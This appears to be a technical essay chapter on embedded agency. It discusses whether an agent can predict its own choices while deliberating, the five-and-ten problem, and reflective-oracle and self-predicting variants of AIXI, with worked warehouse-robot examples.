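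Some questions require the robot to use a more detailed model even when nothing is broken. The two-state model of a working processor predicts aisle choices exactly but doesn't predict heat, so it can't help in the Heating Up game, where the reward depends on how much heat the robot's thinking produces. A processor slowed by heat makes the same choices as a cool one, but it makes them too late for a crate on a moving belt.

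The comparison between models also runs in the cabinet, so a bad memory cell could corrupt the temperature log or the calculated odds. A separate circuit that writes known patterns to the memory and reads them back would give the robot evidence that doesn't depend on the suspect cells.

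## Predicting your own choice while making it

A robot that models itself as a program can forecast both its hardware faults and its own choices. Suppose the warehouse robot's log shows that it took the left aisle on 30 of its last 100 trips with a similar load. Someone who read the log would give "left" a probability of 0.3 on the next trip. Philosophers disagree about whether the robot itself can hold such a probability while it is deciding which aisle to take.

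The philosopher Isaac Levi held that an agent can't predict its own choice while making it. He coined the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction" for this view and defended it again in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (2007). *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?* (Rabinowicz 2002) distinguishes a weak thesis, that a deliberating agent never gives any of its options a probability of zero or one, from a strong thesis, that it gives them no probabilities at all. Each thesis is compatible with an onlooker predicting the choice.

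The strong thesis matters for embedded agents because a joint distribution over actions and percepts assigns a probability to every action. If the thesis is right, an agent can't use such a distribution to deliberate.

### The betting argument

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, starts from the common view that an agent's bets reveal its probabilities. If the robot thinks the dock door is open with probability 0.6, it will pay up to 6 points for a bet that pays 10 when the door is open. Its betting rate is the highest price it will pay divided by the prize.

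Now the bet is about which aisle the robot itself will choose. The right aisle is worth 10 points and the left aisle 9. The table gives the robot's total for each combination of betting and driving choices under three offers.

| | Bet on left: costs 10, pays 15 | Bet on left: costs 1, pays 1.5 | Bet on right: costs 4.9, pays 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bet, go left | 14 | 9.5 | 4.1 |
| Take the bet, go right | 0 | 9 | 10.1 |
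| Refuse the bet, go left | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Refuse the bet, go right | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Both bets on the left cost two-thirds of their prize, so a robot that gives "left" a probability of 0.3 ought to refuse them. But it does best by taking the large bet and going left, because the net gain of 5 points raises the value of the left aisle from 9 to 14. It refuses the small bet, which has the same odds. The robot's choice depends on whether the net gain is more than 1 point, not on the odds, so it has no betting rate for going left. Spohn concludes that it has no probability for going left either.

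Levi uses a bet on the act that the agent already prefers, as in the last column. The robot comes out ahead at any price below 5, so its betting rate for "right" is 1. If betting rates are probabilities, the robot is certain that it will go right. Levi also holds that an act is not a real option for an agent that is certain it won't perform it. The left aisle is therefore not an option, and the rule "choose the best option" has only one to choose from. The same would happen in every decision, so principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi argues that anyone who wants these principles to rule out some options should not give deliberating agents probabilities for their options. He doesn't claim that an agent with such probabilities contradicts itself.

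### What a bet can't measure

Rabinowicz objects that taking a bet on an act is different from deciding to perform it. Suppose the robot takes the large bet on going left but thinks there is only a 0.6 chance that it will go left. The bet leaves it with 0.6 × 14 + 0.4 × 0 = 8.4 points on average, less than the 10 it gets by refusing the bet and going right. Spohn's argument therefore works only if the robot is sure it will follow the bet with the best act, which means it is already predicting its own choice.

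Levi answers that "take the bet and go left" is a single option under the agent's control. An agent that can choose this option has no reason to doubt that it will go left. If it does doubt this, it is treating going left as outside its control and isn't deliberating about it.

Levi seems to be right on this point, and Rabinowicz grants that a deliberating agent has no ordinary betting rates for its present options. Unlike Levi, though, he concludes that a probability is not always a betting rate. Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016), gives an example that doesn't involve deliberation. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight. If a bet paid him a million dollars for falling asleep, he would lie awake worrying about it, and his confidence would drop. The bet changes the probability it is supposed to measure, but he was confident before anyone offered it.

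Rabinowicz also describes an offer that could measure the robot's probability for "left" without giving the robot a new motive. If the robot accepts, it commits to a bet on "left" with a prize of 10 points before it learns whether it must buy or sell the bet. It has no idea which, so it judges the offer by the worse of the two cases. If its probability for "left" is 0.3, a price of 3 makes buying and selling both worth 0 on average. At a price of 4, selling is worth 1 point but buying loses 1, so the robot refuses. It accepts only a price of 3, and that price reveals its probability. Rabinowicz admits that agents are hardly ever this uncertain about what an offer will require of them. The example shows that the probability could affect behavior, even if nobody could measure it this way in practice.

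Hájek has further objections to Levi's version. A rational agent need not be certain that it will choose rationally, since it may have evidence of past mistakes. Even if it is certain, it may not yet know which option is best. Until the warehouse robot has computed that the aisles are worth 10 and 9, going left remains a serious possibility. Levi's argument works best for an agent that has nothing to deliberate about because it sees the value of every option at once.

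### Present and future acts

A similar argument would apply to predictions about future choices. If someone offers the robot a bet today on which aisle it takes tomorrow, the bet will give it a new motive tomorrow. Yet few people would conclude that agents can't assign probabilities to their own future acts. Rabinowicz suggests measuring these probabilities with an imaginary bet that the agent forgets right after making it, so that the bet can't influence tomorrow's choice. This doesn't help when the agent bets and chooses at the same moment, because it has no time to forget.

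Levi accepts probabilities for future acts and says that agents can take the same attitude to their own later choices as to other people's. Spohn is more reluctant. When he says that he is unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter, he interprets this as meaning that he is unlikely to face a situation in which shorts would be the best choice. This reading works for an agent that always does what is best, but not for a robot whose log shows that it often takes a corner too fast when slowing down would be better.

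Agents with such records need to plan around them. *Self Prediction in Practical Reasoning* (2020) rejects a blanket ban on using self-predictions in deliberation, but holds that the standards an ideal agent would follow still apply to some degree to imperfect ones. If the robot expects to take the corner too fast on its way back, it has a reason to load fewer crates now, but that prediction gives it no reason to speed when it reaches the corner.

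### Are the probabilities idle?

Spohn's other argument doesn't mention bets. An agent compares its acts by their expected utility, the average value of their possible results:

$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\, U(a, s)$$

Here $P(s \mid a)$ is the probability of result $s$ if the agent performs act $a$, and $U(a, s)$ is the value of that result. The formula does not include the probability of $a$ itself. Since that probability affects neither the agent's preferences nor its choices, Spohn sees no sense in attributing it to the agent.

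He points out that the ban must then cover more than acts. Suppose a delivery is late with probability 0.2 if the robot goes left and 0.6 if it goes right. If the robot gives "late" an overall probability of 0.3, its probability $q$ for "left" must satisfy $0.2q + 0.6(1-q) = 0.3$, so $q$ is 0.75. A robot that can't assign a probability to "left" therefore can't assign one to "late" either.

Hájek regards this spread as a serious drawback. If he is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and his wife will worry only if he picks Iraq, he can't say how likely she is to worry. Self-locating uncertainty makes the problem worse. An agent that knows it is one of two deciders, but not which one, would have to give up its forecasts about both to be sure of obeying the ban. The robot that can't tell which warehouse it is in therefore couldn't forecast either robot's next turn.

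Rabinowicz responds more directly to the objection that assigning probabilities to your own choices is useless. Even a useless probability need not do harm, and the evidence behind it doesn't disappear when deliberation starts. Such probabilities may also be useful. For example, a robot with 1,000 possible routes and time to examine only ten could skip those it has almost never chosen.

In some theories, an agent deliberates by revising these probabilities. Hájek cites the philosopher Brian Skyrms, whose model agent assigns a probability to each option and uses these probabilities to calculate the options' expected utilities. It then raises the probability of every option whose expected utility is above the average, weighted by its current probabilities, and repeats the calculation. Deliberation ends when one option's probability is practically 1. In a variant by Frank Arntzenius, it can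 end at any stable set of probabilities.

The repetition matters in an example called Death in Damascus. A man can spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and believes that Death has predicted his choice and will be waiting in that city. As he leans towards Aleppo, he thinks Death is more likely to be there, so Damascus looks safer. As he leans back towards Damascus, Aleppo looks safer again. Explaining his hesitation requires tracking how his probabilities for his own acts change.

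James Joyce, a defender of causal decision theory, argues in *Levi on causal decision theory* (2002) that deliberating agents can have beliefs about their own acts, and need them. Being confident that "I am deciding to go left" can make it true, so an agent may raise that confidence as the left aisle comes to look better, without waiting for outside evidence. But Joyce agrees with Spohn that it is always a mistake to infer "I should do this" from "I am likely to do this."

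The idleness argument therefore supports the rule that an agent comparing its options should not count an act's own probability for or against that act. The agent may still have that probability and use it for something else, such as deciding which routes to examine.

### The restricted thesis

Hájek raises another difficulty, about timing. Suppose that in the afternoon he gives probability 1/2 to choosing red wine at dinner. At seven he starts to deliberate, and under the strong thesis he no longer has a probability for that choice, although he has learned nothing that undermines the earlier one. Once he has decided, he has a probability again. Neither change follows the ordinary rule for updating on evidence.

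Liu and Price (2019), in *Heart of DARCness*, reply that gaps like this are common in any reasoner that takes time to update. Their example is a detective called Marple, who is 75% sure before lunch that the butler did it. Over lunch she finds new evidence, and she spends the afternoon thinking it over. Reporting her confidence as 75% that afternoon would be misleading, but she has no new figure yet. A deliberating agent is likewise still updating its view of what it will do.

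This explains the gap but doesn't make it necessary, since a faster thinker would have a shorter one. For a deeper reason, Liu and Price turn to the philosopher Richard Moran's work on how people know their own minds. To find out whether they believe it is raining, people normally consider the weather, not their own psychology. Liu and Price think questions about one's present choices work the same way. If a guesthouse owner asks a guest "Will you have toast today?" and then "Do you expect to have toast today?", the guest can answer the second question only by settling the first. The owner could sensibly ask for a prediction about tomorrow, because the guest isn't ordering tomorrow's breakfast yet.

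Liu and Price defend the restricted thesis that while an agent deliberates about an act, it can't also treat the act as something to predict from evidence about itself. They allow that the agent may keep a record of an earlier probability, or have a tentative view that comes from deliberation so far. A phone in the guest's pocket might predict the order very accurately, but they don't count the phone as part of the agent because it doesn't share responsibility for the order. They accept that the thesis fails if "agent" is used more broadly.

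Much of the remaining dispute is about words. In *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (2019), Liu and Price argue that Joyce and the defenders of the thesis differ mainly over whether an intention counts as a kind of belief. Vavova, replying to Hájek, introduces the thesis as a rule against taking predictions into account while deliberating. That rule is about using a probability, while Hájek mainly argues against the claim that a rational deliberator can't have one.

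*Prediction and Decision* (2026) uses a thought experiment to distinguish predicting an action from deciding on it. Neuroscientists put a chip in a volunteer's brain that controls their thoughts and behavior, and announce that it will send the volunteer for a walk at lunchtime. The volunteer believes them and predicts the walk. If the volunteer decided to go for a walk, they would also have a view of the future, but it would be based on reasons for walking rather than evidence that the walk is likely.

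For the robot, this depends on its design. One part of its program can calculate 0.3 from the log while another part compares the aisles, so a machine can certainly hold a probability for its own act while it deliberates. Rabinowicz describes a similar division of the mind as a way to make the strong thesis more plausible. The part that forms beliefs has access to the prediction, but the part that chooses does not. This leaves only a restriction on how the choosing part may use the number.

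### An agent that is certain of its act

Certainty causes a different problem, which remains even if ordinary probabilities for acts are harmless. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate it with the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it wants as much money as possible. Suppose it somehow becomes certain that it will take the five. To evaluate the alternative by conditioning, it has to calculate

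$$P(\text{get } 10 \mid \text{take the ten}) = \frac{P(\text{get } 10 \text{ and take the ten})}{P(\text{take the ten})} = \frac{0}{0}$$

which is undefined. The agent could have a conditional probability that doesn't come from this ratio, an approach Hájek favors for other reasons. But then it could believe that taking the ten would earn nothing. It never takes the ten, so it never finds out that this is wrong.

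Making the probability small but positive doesn't guarantee a sensible answer. Suppose the robot takes the ten only once in 1,000 runs, always because of a fault in its gripper, and the faulty gripper destroys the bill nine times in ten. The robot then gets 1 dollar on average when it takes the ten. Judged by that average, the five looks better, although the robot would have gotten 10 dollars with a working gripper.

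An agent that reasons by proof can make the wrong choice even if it doesn't start out certain that it will make that choice. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that knows its own code and searches for a proof that taking the five pays more than taking the ten. It takes the five if it finds a proof and the ten otherwise. Let $S$ be the sentence "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0".

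1. Suppose $S$ has a proof. With enough time, the agent finds it and takes the five.
2. The agent gets 5, so the first half of $S$ is true. The second half is also true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false.
3. A proof of $S$ would therefore make $S$ true, and the agent can prove this about itself.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, states that a system able to prove "if $S$ is provable, then $S$ is true" can also prove $S$.
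5. So $S$ does have a proof. The agent finds it and takes the five.

Searching for longer doesn't help, because a long enough search leads the agent to the proof. AIXI avoids the problem because its model, unlike an embedded agent's, takes the action as an input. These examples give the weak thesis a practical justification, since an agent that compares acts by conditioning needs to keep every option open until it has compared them. The gripper example shows that the agent also needs its estimate for each act to reflect what would happen if it chose that act deliberately.

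### Forecasts that change the act

A forecast can also influence the choice it describes, as when the robot reads a screen at a junction before turning. Suppose the robot now tends to follow the screen, and goes left with probability $0.2 + 0.6p$ when the screen gives "left" a probability of $p$. A consistent forecast has to equal the probability it produces:

$$p = 0.2 + 0.6p, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 0.5$$

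A forecaster can find this value by repeatedly correcting its prediction. If it starts at 0.9, its next predictions are 0.74, 0.644 and 0.586, and each step removes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5.

Some rules, like the contrary robot's, have no consistent forecast. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) considers the more general claim that it may be impossible to predict a free agent's act, even if the agent doesn't choose at random and we have full information about it and its situation.

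Other rules have several consistent forecasts. Suppose the forklift drivers also read the screen and clear whichever aisle the robot is more likely to take. The robot tries to take the cleared aisle, but it misses the turn 10% of the time if that aisle is on the left and 5% of the time if it is on the right. A cleared left aisle earns 10 points, a cleared right aisle earns 6, and an uncleared aisle earns nothing. If the screen shows exactly 0.5, the drivers clear neither aisle, and the robot is equally likely to end up in either.

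| Forecast of "left" | Aisle cleared | True probability of "left" | Average log loss | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Left | 0.9 | 0.33 | 9 |
| 0.5 | Neither | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.05 | Right | 0.05 | 0.20 | 5.7 |

All three forecasts give exactly the right probability. Their log losses differ only because some outcomes are easier to predict than others. A forecaster that minimized its log loss would show 0.05, and the robot would earn 3.3 points less per trip than it would with a forecast of 0.9.

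The philosopher David Velleman describes a similar freedom in people's beliefs about their own decisions. If believing that you will go left or right would make you go that way, you can adopt either belief and the evidence will support it. Joyce takes this to be central to agency, because it lets an agent settle what to believe by considering which act it prefers. In the warehouse, a robot that picks the forecast of 0.9 because that forecast earns more points is deciding to go left. If a separate program picks the forecast, that program makes the decision for the robot.

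## Building agents that predict their own actions

An agent can assign probabilities to its own actions while it deliberates, so a designer can try to build one that predicts its actions as well as its percepts. Most attempts start from AIXI, and their first obstacle is that none of the worlds AIXI considers contains AIXI itself.

### Why AIXI can't contain itself

As with Solomonoff's $M$, a computer can approximate AIXI's mixture of hypotheses from below, with estimates that never decrease. AIXI's choices are harder to approximate because they depend on comparing values computed from forecasts. Each forecast is a ratio of two of the mixture's probabilities, so an estimate of it can rise or fall. Suppose a long calculation puts the left aisle at 0.61 and the right aisle at 0.60. Another slow program may then produce output that reverses the order, and this can happen repeatedly. If the aisles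 are exactly equal, the calculation may never settle. AIXI is therefore harder to compute than any environment in its hypothesis class, so the class can't include it.

Adding the missing agent to the class doesn't help. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains for two agents that model each other, a new hypothesis changes the mixture, the new mixture changes the best policy, and that policy may also be missing from the class.

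More computing power doesn't solve the problem either. An oracle is an idealized device that answers questions no computer can, such as whether a program ever stops. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, points out that a deterministic oracle isn't strong enough to compute the best predictor for programs that use it. A stronger oracle can, but it also allows new programs, and it can't compute the best predictor for those.

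### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to make AIXI predict itself. Their joint AIXI applies Solomonoff induction to the whole record of actions and percepts, as if a single program had printed all of it. To forecast the result of an action, it conditions on that action:

$$M(e_t \mid a_1 e_1 \ldots a_t) = \frac{M(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_t e_t)}{M(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_t)}$$

It then plans for maximum reward with these forecasts.

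In AIXI, an action never changes the weights of the hypotheses, but in joint AIXI it does. Suppose the robot has two equally likely hypotheses. Under the first, it goes left with probability 0.9 and the left aisle is clear. Under the second, it goes left with probability 0.1 and the left aisle is blocked. If it supposes that it goes left, the first hypothesis becomes nine times as likely as the second, so the robot expects a clear aisle with probability 0.9. AIXI would keep that probability at 0.5. Joint AIXI therefore treats its own choices as evidence about the world, as in evidential decision theory.

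Joint AIXI's actions are still too hard for its hypotheses to compute, so Solomonoff's guarantee doesn't cover the record. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions. In their test environment, the action is 0 or 1, and the percept is a reward equal to the action. They show that for some sequence of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns even this simple rule. At infinitely many steps, its probability for the correct percept stays below some fixed number less than one, so the product of its probabilities for the correct percepts falls to zero. For AIXI, the same product stays above a fixed positive number whatever the actions are, because the copying rule is one of its environment programs.

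Kusum explains how the adversary succeeds. The adversary uses the predictor's forecasts to choose each action. No ordinary program can compute those forecasts, so none generates the full record.

A small change repairs part of the damage. $M$'s probabilities for the next bit can sum to less than one, so the agent can rescale them:

$$\hat{M}(b \mid x) = \frac{M(b \mid x)}{M(0 \mid x) + M(1 \mid x)}$$

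If $M$ gives the correct bit 0.6 and the wrong bit 0.01, rescaling raises the probability of the correct bit to 0.984. Wyeth and Hutter show that with this change the forecasts approach certainty in every deterministic environment that keeps producing percepts, even against an adversary. Rescaling could not work if $M$ had favored the wrong percept, so the original fault must be that the missing probability belongs to programs that stop.

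The theorem sets no limit on how long learning takes, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to environments that involve chance. They also mention a second variant, which they consider arguably more natural, that reweights hypotheses only by how well they predicted percepts, not actions. Its forecasts are never worse than AIXI's by more than a constant factor, so it learns the copying rule too.

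The negative theorem shows that a guarantee is missing, but nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose the harmful actions itself. In the test environment, action 1 always earns the higher reward. An agent that kept choosing it would produce an endless string of 1s, which Solomonoff induction learns easily.

### Reflective oracles

A reflective oracle removes the mismatch between the agent and its hypotheses. It answers questions about programs that may consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program $T$, a history $x$ and a threshold $p$, and asks whether $T$ outputs 1 after $x$ with probability greater than $p$. In the definition used by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, each program and history has a number $q$ such that

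$$P(T \text{ outputs } 1) \;\le\; q \;\le\; 1 - P(T \text{ outputs } 0)$$

The oracle answers "yes" if $p < q$ and "no" if $p > q$. If $p = q$, it may answer at random.

The two bounds differ only when the program may run forever. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. Then $q$ can be anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The oracle in effect divides the remaining 0.2 between the two outputs, so the forecasts always sum to one.

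Randomizing at $p = q$ resolves the case of the contrary robot, which does the opposite of any forecast. Suppose the robot asks whether its probability of going left is above one half, then goes right if the answer is "yes" and left if it is "no".

1. If $q$ were above one half, the oracle would always say "yes". The robot would always go right, so its probability of going left would be 0.
2. If $q$ were below one half, the oracle would always say "no", and the robot would always go left.
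3. So $q$ must be exactly one half, and the oracle may randomize. If it says "yes" with probability $r$, the robot goes left with probability $1 - r$. This equals one half only if $r$ is one half.

A program can also find its own probabilities to any accuracy by asking the oracle questions that each halve the possible range. Ten questions narrow the range to about a thousandth, without the program having to simulate itself. But the program can't reliably tell when a probability exactly equals a threshold, which stops it from contradicting the oracle.

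Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced reflective oracles in 2015 and applied them to single-round games. In the same year, Fallenstein, Taylor and Nate Soares used them to build a reflective version of AIXI. In 2016, Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, so a computer can produce a series of estimates that converges on the right answer, although it cannot determine how close each estimate is. Wyeth and Hutter point out that an algorithm can therefore approximate reflective AIXI and keep improving the approximation for as long as it runs, which is a better result than anyone has shown for AIXI itself.

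### Putting the agent in its own class

The 2016 paper also presented a solution to a problem that the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer posed in 1993. They showed that players in a repeated game learn to predict each other, and end up close to a Nash equilibrium, if each gives some probability to the others' actual strategies. In a Nash equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. But it was hard to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class. Wyeth and colleagues say the 2016 paper didn't fully state or prove a solution to the original problem, and they supply one.

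Their class contains every strategy that a program with the shared oracle can compute. Two constructions keep the agent inside it. The first is a strategy, itself in the class, that gives every member at least a fixed fraction of that member's own probability for any sequence of actions. A player can use it as a forecast of an unknown opponent. The second deals with the comparison that AIXI couldn't complete. Let $V(L)$ and $V(R)$ be the values of going left and right, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The agent builds a program that outputs "left" with probability

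$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,V(L) - V(R) + 1\,]$$

and asks the oracle whether this is above one half. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle says "yes" and the agent goes left. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because either choice is then best.

With these tools, Wyeth and colleagues prove that Bayesian players in a known repeated game eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Players who care mainly about the next round end up choosing heads and tails about equally often.

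If the players don't know the game, the result requires players that each act on an environment drawn at random from their own beliefs. The probability that such a player is within any chosen margin of its best response approaches one, even if the players start out unaware of each other.

### Learning part of a pattern

These guarantees apply when the whole record comes from a program with access to the oracle. Kusum, in a fellowship project that Wyeth co-mentored, shows that a predictor based on a reflective oracle can also learn a rule that covers only part of the record. A rule is any computable pair of bounds on the probability of the next bit. For the copying environment, both bounds equal the action when the next bit is a percept. When the next bit is an action, the bounds are 0 and 1, which allow any probability.

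The proof compares the predictor with a hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecasts but moves any forecast outside the bounds to the nearest bound. In ordinary Solomonoff induction, this hypothesis may not be in the predictor's class, because the predictor's forecasts are too hard to compute. With a reflective oracle, the class contains every hypothesis that a program can compute from those forecasts, so the predictor's log loss can exceed that of this hypothesis by at most a fixed amount.

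Let $d_t$ be the distance from the forecast to the permitted range at step $t$, and let $K$ be the number of bits needed to describe the rule. Then for some constant $C$,

$$2\,E\Bigl[\sum_t d_t^2\Bigr] \le (K + C)\ln 2$$

If $K + C$ is 20, the expected sum of squared distances is at most 6.9. On average, the forecast then misses the permitted range by more than 0.1 at no more than 693 steps, no matter how long the record is or what produces the other bits. The rule can involve chance, so a reflective predictor can also learn that a percept copies the action 80% of the time. Whether the ordinary rescaled predictor can do this is an open question.

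Kusum also proves that the predictor stays calibrated in the long run on every possible sequence, even one that no program with the oracle produces. If the predictor keeps giving probabilities in some range, the frequency of the event on those occasions, counting those near the range's edges for less, eventually gets arbitrarily close to the range.

### Self-AIXI

Reflective AIXI still computes a complete plan before each action. The game-playing programs AlphaZero and MuZero reduce the planning they need by training a network to predict the moves their own search selects. *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2023) uses this idea to define an ideal agent called Self-AIXI.

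Self-AIXI has a mixture of environments, $\xi$, which it updates on its percepts, and a mixture of policies, $\zeta$, which it updates on its own past actions. It chooses

$$a_t = \arg\max_a\, Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a)$$

where $Q_\xi^\zeta(h, a)$ is the expected total reward if the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$ and from then on acts as $\zeta$ predicts. The agent chooses only the next action, and it forecasts the rest as if they were someone else's.

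One-step planning can add up to long-range planning. Suppose the self-model has learned to predict an agent that plans one step ahead. An agent that uses this model to choose its next action is in effect planning two steps ahead. Once the self-model learns to predict that behavior too, the agent in effect plans even further ahead.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's, under two assumptions. The first is that the agent's actual policy is among the policies it considers. They leave the choice of policy class to future work, and Wyeth and colleagues later used reflective oracles to construct a class that contains the policy. The second assumption, called "sensible off-policy", limits how much worse the agent can do after actions it wouldn't normally take. Catt and colleagues conjecture that it holds in all but exotic cases. In experiments with computable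 approximations, Self-AIXI did better than AIXI in three environments and equally well in two.

A story about two islands shows how the second assumption can fail. An agent wants to reach the other island and is an excellent swimmer. It has to jump into the water first, and once there it could swim or let itself sink. Say that arriving is worth 1, staying put 0 and drowning −10. A full planner compares swimming with sinking, sees that it would swim, and jumps. A one-step planner asks what it would in fact do in the water. If it expects to swim with probability $s$, jumping is worth

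$$s - 10(1 - s) = 11s - 10$$

so it jumps only if $s$ is above 10/11, or about 91%. An agent that is 80% sure stays on the island, and it never gets the experience that would show it can trust itself. Wyeth says the "sensible off-policy" assumption in effect stipulates that the agent will swim, so it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth combines these ideas in an agent he calls self-reflective AIXI. Like joint AIXI, it has a single joint distribution over actions and percepts, but it also uses a reflective oracle. It chooses its next action by comparing the expected reward given each option, and it predicts its later actions. Its own policy is in its hypothesis class, so its forecasts converge along the history it actually produces. One-step planning also lets it learn that it won't always control its later actions, for example because radiation might flip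 bits in its memory.

This flexibility also causes the island problem. An agent that plans its whole future can rely on itself to swim, but it can't represent the chance that something will interfere with its actions. Wyeth expects some such trade-off.

Self-reflective AIXI therefore needs some self-trust. If it is certain that it will always act as a one-step planner in the true environment, its policy is optimal. In July 2025 Wyeth offered a proof that near-certainty is enough for nearly optimal behavior in deterministic environments. He has since added a note that the theorem is broken, because the agent can undervalue actions it doesn't expect to take. He thinks a special kind of oracle might repair the theorem, but he doubts the theorem is true as stated.

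The island example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it is a sound planner and that a sound planner would stay put. The remaining 1% is the possibility that it malfunctions, jumps and sinks. Jumping would then be strong evidence of a malfunction, so the agent expects a jump to be fatal and stays put, as it predicted. The faulty gripper made the ten-dollar bill look bad in the same way.

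After reading its own source code, an agent might assign some actions a probability close to zero. It would never have to divide by zero, because its distribution gives every finite history a nonzero probability. But Wyeth leaves open how well the agent would judge such unlikely actions.

### Beliefs about whole universes

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and colleagues at Google study agents of this type when they meet one another. Their hypotheses are universes. A universe $\lambda$ gives probabilities for an agent's actions as well as for its percepts, including the effects of any other agents. When the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, it updates its belief in each universe:

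$$w(\lambda \mid h, a) = w(\lambda \mid h)\,\frac{\lambda(a \mid h)}{\rho(a \mid h)}$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the universe and $\rho$ is the mixture of all the universes. The agent then updates on the percept in the same way. Self-AIXI learns about its policy only from its actions and about its environment only from its percepts, but this agent can learn about either one from both its actions and its percepts.

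Whether an agent models itself or only its environment matters when another agent resembles it. Suppose a robot's program takes 100 bits to describe, and "the second robot runs the same program" takes 5. Two robots with the same program then take 105 bits to describe, and two with unrelated programs of that length take 200. A simplicity prior over universes therefore favors worlds in which agents are alike. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that under Solomonoff's prior an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. If the prior treated policy and environment as independent, the agent would behave exactly like one that models only its environment.

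The main convergence result assumes that the hypothesis class contains the true universe, including the agent. Under this assumption, the agent's forecasts of its own actions and percepts become accurate. In repeated games, such agents come close to a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. To satisfy the assumption, Meulemans and colleagues use either a reflective oracle or the reflective universal inductor, a new construction that they prove exists. This inductor is a universal predictor that the programs in its own hypothesis class can consult.

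### Playing against a twin

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent plays one round against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose the agent gives probability 0.45 to a universe where both cooperate, 0.45 to one where both defect, and 0.05 to each of the two where their choices differ. If it cooperates, only two of these universes remain possible, with weights 0.45 and 0.05. The copy then also cooperates with probability 0.9, so the expected payoff of cooperating is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The expected payoff of defecting is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. The table compares these payoffs with those under other beliefs about the copy.

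| Belief about the copy | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|
| It certainly makes the same choice | 2 | 1 |
| It makes the same choice with probability 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| It makes the same choice with probability 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| It cooperates half the time, whatever the agent does | 1 | 2 |

With these payoffs, cooperating is better whenever the probability of a match is above 3/4. An agent that treats the copy's choice as fixed gains 1 point by defecting, whatever it thinks the copy will do.

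A causal decision theorist will object that the agent's choice doesn't cause the copy's, so the correlation is no reason to cooperate. Meulemans and colleagues defend their evidential rule because it opens ways to cooperate and because it fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and don't easily represent interventions. The first reason won't persuade anyone who thinks defecting is rational. The second is a good reason to study such agents, but it doesn't show that they choose well.

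The convergence result doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Suppose two such agents play repeatedly, and both start with a match probability of 0.7. They defect, see each other defect, and learn nothing direct about what would happen if they cooperated. If they remain pessimistic about cooperating, mutual defection is a subjective embedded equilibrium.

Wyeth finds that with a reflective oracle, a joint mixture and Self-AIXI's separate mixtures agree up to a constant factor, which makes the choice of a joint model look less important. Self-AIXI can therefore learn that it is embedded, and self-reflective AIXI can learn that it isn't. But the constant factor matters least when the agent has a lot of data, and in a single round against a copy of itself it has none, so its initial beliefs decide whether it cooperates.

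### Unlimited computation and the choice of oracle

All these agents have unlimited computing power. Limit computability guarantees that an approximation will eventually converge, but not how soon, so it doesn't help a robot that must turn within a second. Wyeth no longer believes that the theory of AIXI can directly address limited computation. An agent this powerful has no use for a calculator or a notepad, and little reason to think about how to use its computing time. He also sees a risk of building a "theory of nothing", since any agent inside a computationally limited universe is itself limited. But he argues that some problems, such as physical interference with an agent's actions, have little to do with computing power and may be easier to study without limits on it.

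The oracle raises a different difficulty, because many reflective oracles exist and they can give different answers. Suppose a robot asks whether it is more likely than not to go left, and then does what the answer suggests. An oracle that always answers "yes" is right, and so is one that always answers "no", so the robot's choice depends entirely on which oracle it has. Oracles can differ even more on a program that never stops, because they can assign any probabilities to its output. Wyeth and colleagues note that for any probability distribution, however hard to compute, some reflective oracle makes it computable.

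The game results depend on this freedom. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that adding small random amounts to the payoffs in a game like matching pennies can prevent players from learning to predict each other. Rational players randomize only if their options are exactly equally valuable, and the random amounts almost never leave them so. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs, and that the oracle can adjust the players' beliefs until the two options are exactly equal.

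They concede that the assumption that all players share one oracle is hard to justify. The assumption is more reasonable for a single agent that models itself and its surroundings, and they expect that agent's forecasts to converge even if nothing in the world uses an oracle. They suggest more tentatively that the assumption might also suit members of a common culture or parts of one mind. For games between copies of an agent, Wyeth would want a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle, but he hasn't yet studied how it would work.

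## Representing your own destruction

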